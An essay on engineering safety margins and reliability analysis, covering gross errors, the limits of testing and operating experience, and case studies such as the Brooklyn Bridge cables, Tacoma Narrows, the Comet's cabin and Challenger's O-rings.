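There is good reason to keep the old average, because existing structures have been exposed to real storms, mistakes and any failure modes missing from the models. A long record with few collapses is therefore evidence about all of these together, but only for the old rules as they stood. A code writer who removes strength from a component because its calculated index is above the target assumes that the surplus had no use, but it may have protected the component against something the calculation left out.

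Some of the surplus comes from conservative formulas rather than from the factors, which Teichgräber calls "hidden safety". For example, Köhler and colleagues assume that steel beams are on average 15 percent stronger in bending than the standard formula predicts. If an engineer switches to a more accurate formula but keeps the old partial factors, the new beams will be weaker than the old ones. Teichgräber therefore wants code writers to adjust the factors whenever better models replace conservative ones.

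Code writers could instead derive the target from costs. Vrouwenvelder's basic rule is to minimise the cost of building plus the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure. Suppose a collapse would cost £20 million. Spending £10,000 to lower its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 saves £18,000 on average, so it is worth doing. Spending another £10,000 to reach 1 in 100,000 saves only £1,800. Under this rule the target should be less strict where extra safety is expensive, but Vrouwenvelder points out that the European target does not depend on the cost of safety. The code also does not explain whether the target is based on economics or on protecting lives.

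### The cost of too much caution

A calculation that includes several cautious assumptions can greatly exaggerate a risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, studied how US agencies estimated cancer risks from chemicals. The agencies assumed, for instance, that factories ran at full capacity and that some people spent their whole lives at the most polluted spot. Each assumption may be reasonable on its own, but the exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent quantities and the analyst doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high.

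Exaggerating risks would do less harm if analysts exaggerated them all equally, because regulators could still deal with the largest first. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example of unequal exaggeration. Substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators ban B and people switch to A, the ban increases the number of cancers.

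A similar mismatch arose in 1985, when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed reducing the lead in petrol. The agency expected this to lower the number of children with potentially hazardous lead levels by 150,000 and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Critics objected that refiners might add more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had extrapolated the benzene risk from workers who breathed concentrations more than a thousand times higher than those in ordinary air, but for lead it had counted only harm documented near current levels. It still tightened the limit, partly because the benzene risk looked small even on the cautious estimate. The case therefore shows how a comparison can be distorted, but not that the distortion led to a bad decision.

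Nichols and Zeckhauser want analysts to report the expected risk and leave caution to decision-makers. If there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance that it causes 10, the expected number is 1.9. A regulator who cares greatly about cancer can then spend more to prevent each case, without inflating the estimated number of cases. In Discover Magazine's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the charge, supported by some in Congress, that analysts are too cautious. The factor of 32 from doubling five quantities also holds only if the analyst has found every way the chemical does harm. If the analyst missed a route of exposure, the estimate could still be too low.

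The same argument applies to structures, because the money spent on extra steel and concrete could protect people elsewhere. Thoft-Christensen cites British figures for 1970 to 1973, when structural failures killed about 14 people a year. Travelling by car was 28,000 times more deadly per hour of exposure. He suggests that an extra £1 million might save more lives in road safety or health care than in stronger buildings. This is a better reason not to strengthen structures generally than to weaken any of them, since the existing margins may be why so few people died.

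Safety law sometimes requires a similar comparison. Under a test of reasonable practicability, such as the one in British law, an employer or builder must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Applying the test requires an estimate of that risk. An engineer can make one for extra steel that protects against overloading, but has no such estimate for an unknown failure mode.

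For familiar structures, the overall collapse record at least puts an upper limit on the risk from unknown failure modes. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 buildings collapse each year from all causes, which is at most 1 in 2,000 over fifty years. If a collapse would cost £10 million, counting the lives lost, then extra steel that prevented every collapse would save no more than £5,000 per building on average. Unknown failure modes therefore could not justify spending £200,000 on that steel unless the building was much more dangerous than most. The limit is less reliable for failures that take decades to develop, like the one that brought down the Silver Bridge after forty years, and new kinds of structure have no record from which to calculate a limit.

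### Gross errors

The main objection to this approach is that the calculated probabilities do not describe how often structures really fail. One of Thoft-Christensen's own examples is a British bridge built in 1975, with an initial reliability index of 11.5 against one form of collapse. Taken literally, that means its chance of failing in that way was less than 1 in 10³⁰. The calculation leaves out the vastly larger chance that somebody misread a drawing or used the wrong material.

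Thoft-Christensen, a reliability engineer, describes target probabilities as "operational or notional", tools for making decisions that should not be taken as real frequencies. He defines a gross error as a major mistake in planning, design, analysis, construction, use or maintenance that could cause failure. Unlike an unusually weak piece of steel, such a mistake makes the whole statistical model wrong.

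He illustrates this with a steel part whose strength has a mean of 380 and a standard deviation of 25, in newtons per square millimetre. The stress from the load has a mean of 230 and a standard deviation of 43. The index is 3.02 and the probability of failure is 0.0013. If a builder uses a lower grade of steel by mistake, the mean strength drops to 280, the index to 1.00, and the probability of failure rises to 0.16. Even if this happens in only 1 case in 100, the overall probability becomes

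0.99 × 0.0013 + 0.01 × 0.16 ≈ 0.0029

which is more than double the calculated figure.

Studies of real failures suggest that mistakes like this cause most of them. Ren reviewed research that attributes 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error, and Love (2011) cites a 1976 study that attributes 80 to 90 percent to gross errors. One study in Ren's review covered 800 failures in Europe, and another covered 604 in the United States. The studies' results differ on whether more mistakes occur in design or construction, but overall they show roughly equal numbers in each.

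If errors outside the calculation cause 60 to 90 percent of failures, and the calculation is right about the rest, then structures fail between 2.5 and 10 times as often as calculated. But the calculation may also be wrong about the rest, and hidden safety would make it too pessimistic. The record of failures is also incomplete, because many countries do not require owners to report failures that injure nobody. The three European formulas show how hard the probabilities are to check. Their average indices run from 3.48 to 3.74, so the formula with the lowest index should lead to nearly three times as many failures as the one with the highest. Different countries have used them for about twenty years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has raised failure rates.

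The high share of failures attributed to human error does not mean that unknown failure modes are rare. Ren warns that people judge something to be "human error" in hindsight, and that nearly any failure can qualify because people design and build everything. Thoft-Christensen counts unrecognised failure modes as gross errors. He separates ignorance across the whole profession, such as early engineers' ignorance of fatigue, from ignorance or oversight by one engineer, and only the first involves an unknown failure mode.

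The second kind seems to be much more common. Thoft-Christensen describes a study of 120 building failures in which more than 60 percent resulted from inexperienced staff. About half of the 120 happened mainly because someone did not understand a relevant design concept, such as the tendency of an unsupported beam to twist sideways. Other engineers already knew about these dangers. Vrouwenvelder likewise considers completely unknown dangers very rare, and thinks forgotten or underestimated ones matter more.

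### Would larger margins help?

Defenders of the probabilistic approach reply, much as Beeby did, that gross errors call for better checking rather than larger safety factors. Thoft-Christensen says minor increases in partial factors would not have prevented most of the failures engineers have analysed. In the wrong-steel example, the part would need about 42 percent more steel to bring its index back to 3.02. Checking which grade the supplier delivered is much cheaper than adding that much steel to every part.

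Extra strength still gives some protection against such errors. With 10 percent more steel, the part made from the wrong grade would have a failure probability of about 0.06 instead of 0.16. Whether the extra steel is worth its price depends on how often the error occurs. Thoft-Christensen calculated which average strength would minimize the total expected cost of a hypothetical structure, including the cost of failure. Errors hardly changed the answer when they affected fewer than 2 percent of structures. At 5 percent, moderate errors justified noticeably more strength, but ignoring them raised the total expected cost by at most 15 percent. He cautions that other assumptions could give other results.

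Thorburn and MacArthur warned in 1993 that too much emphasis on partial factors "disguises the real risk of failure", because gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public. Freudenthal made a similar complaint about the single safety factor. A reliability index of 3.8 can give false confidence just as a safety factor of 2 can, and may give more because the decimal makes it look precise.

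An analyst can account for weaker steel than specified by changing the distribution of strength in the calculation, but Ren notes that this does not work for errors of omission, such as forgetting a load or a way of failing. Few models include such errors. Analysts can apply a correction for omitted risks to the total risk estimate, and Doorn and Hansson would keep safety factors alongside the calculation because omissions are hard to model.

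Engineers can also calculate what happens after damage without knowing its cause. Vrouwenvelder suggests that a reasonable estimate of the initial damage could bring robustness into the same calculations as strength:

probability of collapse = probability of damage × probability of collapse given that damage

Suppose a building has a 1 in 2 chance of collapsing if it loses a column, and a different layout would reduce this to 1 in 20. The new layout makes this kind of collapse ten times less likely, whether a lorry, a gas explosion or something nobody has thought of destroys the column. The engineer still needs the probability of damage to decide whether the new layout is worth its price. The new layout also may not help at all against a cause that weakens every column at once, such as a bad batch of cement.

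## The case for relying on testing and experience

Some engineers and sociologists think people discover unknown failure modes only by testing a technology, using it and studying what goes wrong. A builder, for example, finds out that a batch of cement is bad when somebody crushes a sample or notices cracks in the finished columns, not from a safety factor or a reliability index. In their view, a margin may turn out to be large enough for an unknown failure mode, but nobody can tell beforehand.

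Analysts cannot calculate when this process of discovery is complete. Wortman and Kee (2022) write in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* that only a clairvoyant could be sure how much time must pass before engineers can trust that they have found every important way a reactor's protective systems can fail.

### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) defines an "epistemic accident" as one caused by a false belief about a technology, even though experts had good reasons to hold that belief. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In 1988, an eighteen-foot length of the Boeing 737's cabin roof tore away at 24,000 feet during a flight between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

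Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a torn skin. Metal straps divided the skin into small panels, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and open a single flap. Air would escape through the flap without weakening the rest of the cabin. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. When they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared.

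The aircraft that failed was nineteen years old, flew in warm, salty air and had badly bonded skin panels. Salt water got between the panels and corroded them, which strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at a row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack more than 40 inches long. Engineers already knew about the tiny cracks but believed that none could grow that long between inspections. The accident was therefore partly due to a risk they had underestimated, although they did not expect the cracks to join the way they did.

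Boeing's fatigue test had a safety factor of 2, measured in pressurisation cycles. That margin gave little protection because the corrosion depended on salt, age and poor bonding. A test with a factor of 4 in the same dry laboratory would probably have missed the problem too.

Downer thinks every test has this weakness. A test differs from real use in countless ways, and its designers must decide which differences matter. They base that decision on their existing theory, which may itself be wrong. Boeing's engineers believed cycles were the main cause of fatigue, so they reproduced the cycles and left out the salt.

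The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, and Downer accepts that people can interpret the accident differently. He says that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organisational errors. His argument requires only that some well-founded engineering beliefs are false, which is hard to deny. But it does not establish how common epistemic accidents are, and it is compatible with Vrouwenvelder's view that completely unknown dangers are very rare in ordinary structures. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs.

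He contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which several minor faults combine in a complex system. Perrow's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the same combination of stuck valves and misleading lights might never occur again. An epistemic accident is likely to recur in any aircraft designed on the same false belief, as happened with two Comet airliners in the 1950s. But once investigators find the false belief, engineers can prevent further accidents from it.

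### How much a clean record proves

If nothing has gone wrong yet, the failure rate may be low or people may not have waited long enough. Suppose that each trial has the same independent probability p of failure. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

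(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not a rate of half a percent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

Such tests cannot come close to showing that an airliner meets its safety requirements. American regulators want each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that a billion hours is over 114,000 years. Even a test that long would be too short, because a system that fails once per billion hours on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through its first billion without a failure. The bound requires three billion hours without a failure, which would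 take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If each of Boeing's 150,000 cycles had been an independent trial, the test would have ruled out failure rates above 1 in 50,000 per cycle. But all the cycles were on one properly bonded piece of fuselage, so the test included no trials of badly bonded aircraft in salty air.

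Regulators reach the billion-hour figure by testing parts separately and multiplying their chances of failure. This assumes that the parts fail independently, which did not hold in Hansson's example of the two valves. Aircraft engines may not fail independently either, because birds fly in flocks and may hit more than one engine.

### How airliners became reliable

Despite these weaknesses, the predictions for most modern airliners have turned out to be about right. Downer explains this by arguing that regulators in practice rely on how earlier aircraft performed, rather than on the tests and calculations. They check that the new aircraft differs little from earlier ones and assume that it will be about as safe.

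Relying on testing and experience works in aviation because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to make aircraft lighter and reduce fuel bills, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades before adopting them. The industry also spends heavily on investigating crashes, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, but a lesson about one kind of rivet in one kind of panel remains useful only if the next aircraft has similar rivets and panels.

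Similar designs also let engineers add up the hours flown by many aircraft. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, logs about 18 million hours a year and would need more than 160 years to reach three billion hours. If 25,000 aircraft shared the same system, they would need 33 years. Downer says many types of aircraft have flown enough for service data to test the extreme reliability claimed for them. That seems too strong for an individual system on a single type, though the record gives much better evidence that whole aircraft rarely crash.

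Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had new wings, alloys and landing gear, and flew higher and faster than other airliners. Only fourteen entered service, and by Downer's count they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash in 2000. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. The crash suggests that Concorde was less reliable, since an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights has only about a 5 percent chance of crashing in 50,000. But one crash is too few to show how much less reliable it was. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 1 in 17,000.

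Nuclear reactors have the same shortage of operating experience. About 400 were operating in 2011, and their designs varied much more than those of airliners. If all 400 had been identical and had run for sixty years without an accident, the bound on their accident rate would be 3 / 24,000, or 1 in 8,000 per reactor each year. But there have been accidents, and Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. He therefore thinks the success of aviation is no reason to trust the calculated safety of reactors.

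### Design as a hypothesis

The engineer Henry Petroski reasoned similarly about design in general. He thought of each design as a hypothesis that engineers test first on paper and finally in use. Downer quotes his warning that "even years of successful application" do not prove the hypothesis valid.

A failure can be more informative than years without one. A hanger that has carried 100 units for ten years might have a capacity of 200, as the designer calculated, or only 110. If it breaks at 100, either the calculation was wrong or something has weakened the hanger, and the broken surface may show which.

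A design's success is an especially unreliable guide to whether a larger version will work. An article from the American Institute of Steel Construction, AISC (2006), retells Galileo's stories of big ships and obelisks that broke up even though their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller ones. Doubling every dimension of an obelisk increases its weight eightfold but its cross-sectional area only fourfold. The stress from its own weight therefore doubles, which reduces a safety factor of 2 to 1.

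Petroski therefore wanted engineers to study past failures closely. According to *Case histories and the study of structural failures*, engineers seem to have paid least attention to the lessons of such failures during periods of rapid progress, such as that in bridge building between the 1840s and the 1930s.

### When success misleads

A serious drawback of relying on experience is that most experience consists of success. The management scholars Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that repeated success changes people's beliefs about the odds of failure. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting a working system until something serious goes wrong. This "fine-tuning" makes success less likely. Before the Challenger accident, for instance, NASA treated safe returns with damaged seals as evidence of safety, whereas the physicist Richard Feynman thought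 the damage was a warning.

A manufacturer can reduce a safety factor too far and still see no failures. Suppose that an unsuspected process halves the strength of 1 hanger in 100. The manufacturer sells fifty hangers with a safety factor of 3, then fifty with 2.5, then fifty with 2.2. None of them breaks, because even a weakened hanger in the last batch would still have a factor of 1.1. The manufacturer then reduces the factor to 1.9, and a weakened hanger can no longer carry its load. But there is a 60 percent chance that none of the next fifty is weakened, in which case the new factor will look as safe as the old ones.

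Careful organisations can also misread their own success. Meier (2015), in *Lessons Learned and Murphy's Corollary*, describes this in flight testing. Test teams are supposed to make a dangerous flight only when they are very confident, so most flights go well. Each good result then seems to confirm that the decision to fly was right, even if the team was lucky.

Bridges provide the best-known historical evidence. In 1977 the engineer Paul Sibly wrote a doctoral thesis on failures that occur when designers extend an existing method to a new situation. The thesis, which Petroski described in American Scientist, covered four types of large metal bridge. Sibly and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, also examined 143 structural accidents. Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle* lists the major failures in the pattern they identified: the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907,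 Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several box-girder bridges around 1970. In each case a well-established kind of bridge had a weakness that earlier examples had not exposed. The Geophysical Institute in Alaska describes engineers making a successful design lighter, cheaper and more elegant until it no longer works.

The failures are about thirty years apart, which Petroski attributed to the time it takes for a new generation of engineers to arrive and ignore the old lessons. This regularity is weak evidence, because there are only five dates and someone had to choose which collapses counted as major. The next was due around 2000, and Discover suggested that a collapse in 2007 might have been it. A pattern that allows a seven-year miss is hard to refute. The list also leaves out the bridges that engineers successfully made longer or lighter, so it cannot show how often such changes lead to collapse.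 It does give several examples of a long run of success ending in collapse.

These bridges also pose a problem for Downer's argument, because their designers had long experience and often changed their designs gradually. But airliner manufacturers usually keep a successful design close to its predecessors, whereas the bridge designers kept increasing the demands on theirs. The aviation industry investigates near misses as well as crashes, which matters because gradual changes can still lead to failure if nobody checks how close each one comes to it.

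### Advice for a technology with no record

Designers of a new technology have no record from predecessors to rely on. Wortman and Kee recommend gradually increasing production of anything hazardous. The size of each step matters because, by the zero-failure bound, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n after n clean trials. At that rate, a next stage of n trials would produce about three failures on average, and one of 10n would produce about thirty. Each stage must also last long enough for slow problems to appear. The Silver Bridge stood for forty years before it collapsed, so a five-year trial would not have revealed its problem.

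Gradual use helps only if people can stop when they find a problem. Authorities grounded Concorde for over a year after its crash while engineers modified it, but they could not have recalled a living organism that had spread. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, describes a German company that modified a common bacterium in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added waste containing the live bacteria to soil, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. The lead researcher said that regulators had missed the danger because their first tests used sterile soil, which lacked the microbes that the bacterium affected. Other scientists disputed this account, and the researcher withdrew a claim that regulators had formally approved field trials, but a field trial would still have been a poor way to find out how dangerous the bacterium was.

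Learning from accidents is unacceptable as a main strategy for technologies where even one failure would be a catastrophe. Downer suggests that governments should prepare for meltdowns if they cannot know how reliable their reactors are. For example, they could plan evacuations for a major accident instead of a small leak, and avoid building several reactors on one site, where one can damage the others. He also thinks they may want to reconsider nuclear power itself.

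People who rely on experience still have a good reason to want margins, because a margin can let engineers discover a problem without an accident. In December 1995 an electrical fault shut down a reactor at the South Texas Project. All 57 control rods should have dropped to the bottom of the core, but three stopped up to three inches short, even though the rods had passed their tests before the reactor started. Investigators found that the fuel assemblies could buckle after exposure to radiation, which nobody had known to be a problem in that type of reactor. Wortman and Kee report that the rods had enough reserve to keep the reactor shut down anyway. The failure was mild, since the other 54 rods worked and the three were almost fully inserted, but it led the plant to carry out extra tests and the supplier to change its fuel design.

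A margin can also hide a problem. The hangers with a safety factor of 3 would still have held after losing half their strength. To discover the weakening before reducing the factor, the manufacturer would have had to take some down and measure their remaining strength.

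## Whether margins have covered unforeseen mechanisms

A margin protects against an unforeseen mechanism only if the mechanism acts through the quantity that has the reserve and the reserve is large enough. For example, spare strength in a hanger can make up for weakened steel, but not for a hook that pulls out of the ceiling. This helps explain why a large margin protected the Brooklyn Bridge but not the Tacoma Narrows Bridge or two Comet airliners.

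Suppose that a hanger has a safety factor of 2 and, by the usual reliability calculation, a 0.0002 chance of failing from known causes. An unknown mechanism that has nothing to do with the hanger's strength adds a chance of 0.001. The owner then pays for a quarter more strength, which raises the factor to 2.5. If load and capacity vary as much as in Design 1, the probabilities change as follows:

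| Cause of failure | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known causes | 0.0002 | less than 0.0000001 |
| Unrelated unknown mechanism | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

The hanger's total chance of failure has fallen by about a sixth, though an engineer who calculated only the known causes would think it had fallen more than a thousandfold. Raising the safety factor further cannot bring the total below 0.001.

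Extra strength helps much more if the unknown mechanism halves the hanger's strength. With a safety factor of 2, an affected hanger's average capacity equals its average load, so it has an even chance of failing. Raising the factor to 2.5 lowers that chance to about 13 percent.

### Bad wire in the Brooklyn Bridge

The main cables of the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, contain steel wire that inspectors had rejected. Washington Roebling, the chief engineer, had given the cables a margin of six. In his January 1877 report to the trustees of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge, he explained that the margin had to allow for weathering, imperfect manufacture and the bridge ending up heavier than planned, as bridges nearly always did. It also had to keep the wire from stretching permanently. He accepted a margin of less than three for the anchorages that hold the ends of the cables, because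 they relied on the weight of granite, which he was sure would stay in place.

The fraud began after the trustees gave the wire contract to J. Lloyd Haigh, a Brooklyn manufacturer. According to *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2* (Griggs, 2016), Roebling's inspectors tested the wire at Haigh's factory before delivery, but Haigh replaced approved wire with rejected wire, either overnight or by having the wagons diverted on their way to the bridge. He then submitted the approved wire for testing again. The inspectors noticed that the pile of rejected wire never grew.

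In July 1878, Roebling reported the fraud and estimated that the cables already contained as much as 221 tons of rejected wire. The whole job needed about 3,400 tons. He put the remaining safety factor at five and made Haigh supply 150 extra wires for each cable free of charge. Five seems to have been cautious, because the factor would have fallen only to about 5.6 even if the 221 tons had carried no load, provided they were spread evenly through the cables.

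Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the margin. A *London Review of Books* review of Petroski's *To Forgive Design* credits Washington's father, John Roebling, who conceived the bridge and died in 1869. Sayenga's *The Brooklyn Bridge Experiment* (2018) credits Washington, who wrote the cable specification and used the customary safety factor of the time. The encyclopedia article *Brooklyn Bridge* gives different figures, a reserve of six to eight that fell to four, and attributes the original reserve to the trusses under the deck instead of the cables.

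The cables pass the common-quantity test, since weak wire reduces the pull a cable can withstand and Roebling had designed them to withstand six times the necessary pull. But he had partly foreseen the problem. Imperfect manufacture was on his list, and before the trustees awarded the contract he had advised one of them to look into Haigh. The margin covered an unexpected cause of a familiar problem, which is less impressive than covering an unknown failure mode.

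Roebling considered the cables "perfectly safe, provided nothing further takes place". He needed that condition because the same margin had to cover everything else that might go wrong. Sayenga reports that heavy trains later exceeded the bridge's original capacity for a while. Workers had also joined the wires with about 200,000 small threaded couplings, which required grooves in the wire ends. The joints kept at least 95 percent of the wire's strength in a simple pull, but grooves concentrate stress, and engineers at the time did not recognise the long-term consequences. A continuous wrapping hides most of the wire, so nobody knows how much of the margin is left.

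### Wind at Tacoma Narrows

John Roebling's bridges had a reserve of stiffness as well as strength. According to NASA (2013), he studied suspension bridges that had failed in the wind, then used heavy decks, stiffening trusses and steadying cables to keep his own decks from moving. His 1854 bridge over the Niagara Gorge carried trains and survived heavy winds.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940 with a long, narrow, light and shallow deck. The deck had moved up and down in the wind even during construction. On the morning of 7 November, as the wind reached 42 miles per hour, it was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Then it began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting the roadway 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, according to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, the girders that stiffened the deck buckled, several of the ropes holding it up broke,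 and most of the main span fell into the water.

The US government appointed three engineers to investigate. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, concluded that the bridge was strong enough for all the static (steady) forces that designers usually considered, including wind. They blamed the collapse on oscillations, which the bridge's extreme flexibility had made possible, and warned that the usual standards of stiffness under static forces might not apply to moving ones.

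Engineers now call the final motion torsional flutter. According to Live Science, a cable slipped at midspan, which allowed the deck to twist. The twist changed the angle at which the wind met the deck's solid girders, so the deck took in more energy and twisted further. According to a separate article in STRUCTURE, the wind at the site did not vary regularly enough to cause resonance, which many people blame for the motion. In resonance, a force arrives in time with a structure's natural rhythm, like well-timed pushes on a swing.

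More strength might only have delayed the collapse. If each cycle made the twist 5 percent larger, doubling the twist that the deck could survive would have gained about 14 cycles, or just over a minute at 12 cycles a minute. The real twist did not grow that steadily, or the deck would not have lasted an hour, but strength is still a poor defence against forces that grow with the structure's own movement. The bridge needed more stiffness and a different shape. Its replacement, which opened in 1950, had open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck and grates in the roadway to let the wind through.

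Ammann and colleagues noted that wind had already destroyed lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but that engineers had not realised it could affect one this large. Dr. Drang is therefore slightly generous in calling the collapse a failure of the entire profession to see a failure mode. The collapse falls somewhere between an unknown failure mode and an underappreciated risk, and either way the reserve of static strength did not cover it.

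### The Comet's pressure cabin

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The working pressure difference, P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual.

De Havilland gave the Comet's cabin a larger margin than the rules required. According to the British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a cabin had to withstand 1⅓ P without permanent deformation, where P is the working pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air. Its material could reach its breaking strength at 2P. De Havilland designed the Comet for 2½ P, or about 20.6 pounds per square inch, and tested sections of the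 cabin to 2P, or 16.5 pounds per square inch. The company believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, agreed.

De Havilland became aware of the danger of fatigue in pressure cabins around mid-1952, and in 1953 it tested one of its cabin sections further. By September the section had gone through about 18,000 pressure cycles, and it finally cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights, so the design seemed to have a safety factor of 1.8 in cycles.

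On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers then modified everything they thought might have caused the accident, including the engines and controls, but still trusted the cabin because of the 18,000 cycles. Services resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

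Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put the cabin of a third Comet in a tank of water and simulated flights by repeatedly pumping more water into the cabin. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of another 1,830. The break started at the corner of a window. One investigator thought the total of 3,060 might correspond to 2,500 flights in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other sources of fatigue.

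The stress at the window corners was higher than the designers had believed. They had calculated 28,000 pounds per square inch, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. The investigators estimated that the stress at the very edge was more than 40,000 in normal flight. The alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000, so a cabin at twice the normal pressure (2P) should apparently have torn at the corners. It survived because the most highly stressed metal stretched slightly and the surrounding metal took more of the load. This got the cabin through a few high-pressure tests, but in service the corners were highly stressed on every flight.

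The strength test also made the fatigue test misleading. De Havilland had used the same cabin section for both, and stretching it at 2P permanently lowered the stress at the corners when the pressure returned to normal. The section therefore lasted longer than an ordinary Comet, which had never been exposed to such high pressure. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* makes the same point. A 1956 British rule required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

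Chance alone probably does not explain the difference. Supposedly identical structures vary in fatigue life, and the court heard that the longest-lived might last nine or more times as long as the shortest-lived. But the test section lasted 20 times as long as the aircraft lost near Naples. The tank-tested Comet lasted only 3.4 times as long as that aircraft, well within that range.

Extra strength was more relevant here than at Tacoma Narrows, because thicker metal has a lower stress at the same pressure and so takes longer to crack. In June 1953, the Air Registration Board proposed a test with 15,000 cycles at 1⅓ P and suggested that manufacturers might need to design window frames and some joints for 3P to pass. But nobody could work out the number of safe flights from the static safety factor. If, for illustration, fatigue life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of stress, cutting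 the stress by a fifth would triple a life of 900 flights to about 2,700, still far short of 10,000.

By the time of the Comet, engineers had known about metal fatigue for more than a century. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article on it to 1837, but adds that engineers did not yet have good ways to analyse or test a design for it. Wanhill, Molent and Barter write that the metal airliners of the 1930s were designed mainly for static strength, with little or no thought of fatigue in the airframe. The Comet's designers had tested its wings under repeated loading because gusts had already caused wings to fail on other aircraft. Fatigue in the cabin was therefore an underappreciated risk. The court did not blame de Havilland, because the company had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice.

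### Challenger's "safety factor of three"

Before Challenger's last flight, NASA officials concluded that the shuttle's O-ring seal had "a safety factor of three", although nobody had designed that margin into it. Hot gas on an earlier flight had eroded a rubber O-ring to a depth of one-third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep.

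In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, Feynman called this a strange use of the term. He compared the seal to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers of the booster had likewise not intended the O-rings to erode at all.

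The expected erosion was zero, so it could not serve as the load in a safety factor. The officials instead divided the damage that would destroy a seal by the damage they had already seen. That ratio might have been useful if they had understood what controlled the damage, but nobody knew why erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint. They therefore could not rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

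NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had fitted it to data instead of deriving it from the physics. Measured erosion was sometimes twice what the model predicted and sometimes half. When the model predicted erosion of one-third of the radius, two-thirds was therefore quite possible, which would reduce the supposed safety factor from 3 to 1.5. Feynman added that the other numbers in the model were similarly uncertain.

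Even an accurate erosion model would have left out other ways for the seal to fail. Gas had blown past some rings that had eroded only partly or not at all. Physics Today reports that laboratory tests had revealed a gap in the seals under pressure as early as 1977, and that two NASA engineers had urged a redesign. The booster's manufacturer later found that the rubber was less springy at 75°F and barely sprang back when it was colder. A cold ring can have its full thickness and still leak if it does not spring back fast enough to fill a gap. Each joint had a second ring as a backup, but the U.S. House committee that investigated the accident concluded that movement of the joint combined with a stiff ring, or ice in the joint, had pushed the backup out of position. The reserve of rubber therefore fails the common-quantity test, because extra thickness cannot make up for a ring that is too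 stiff or out of position.

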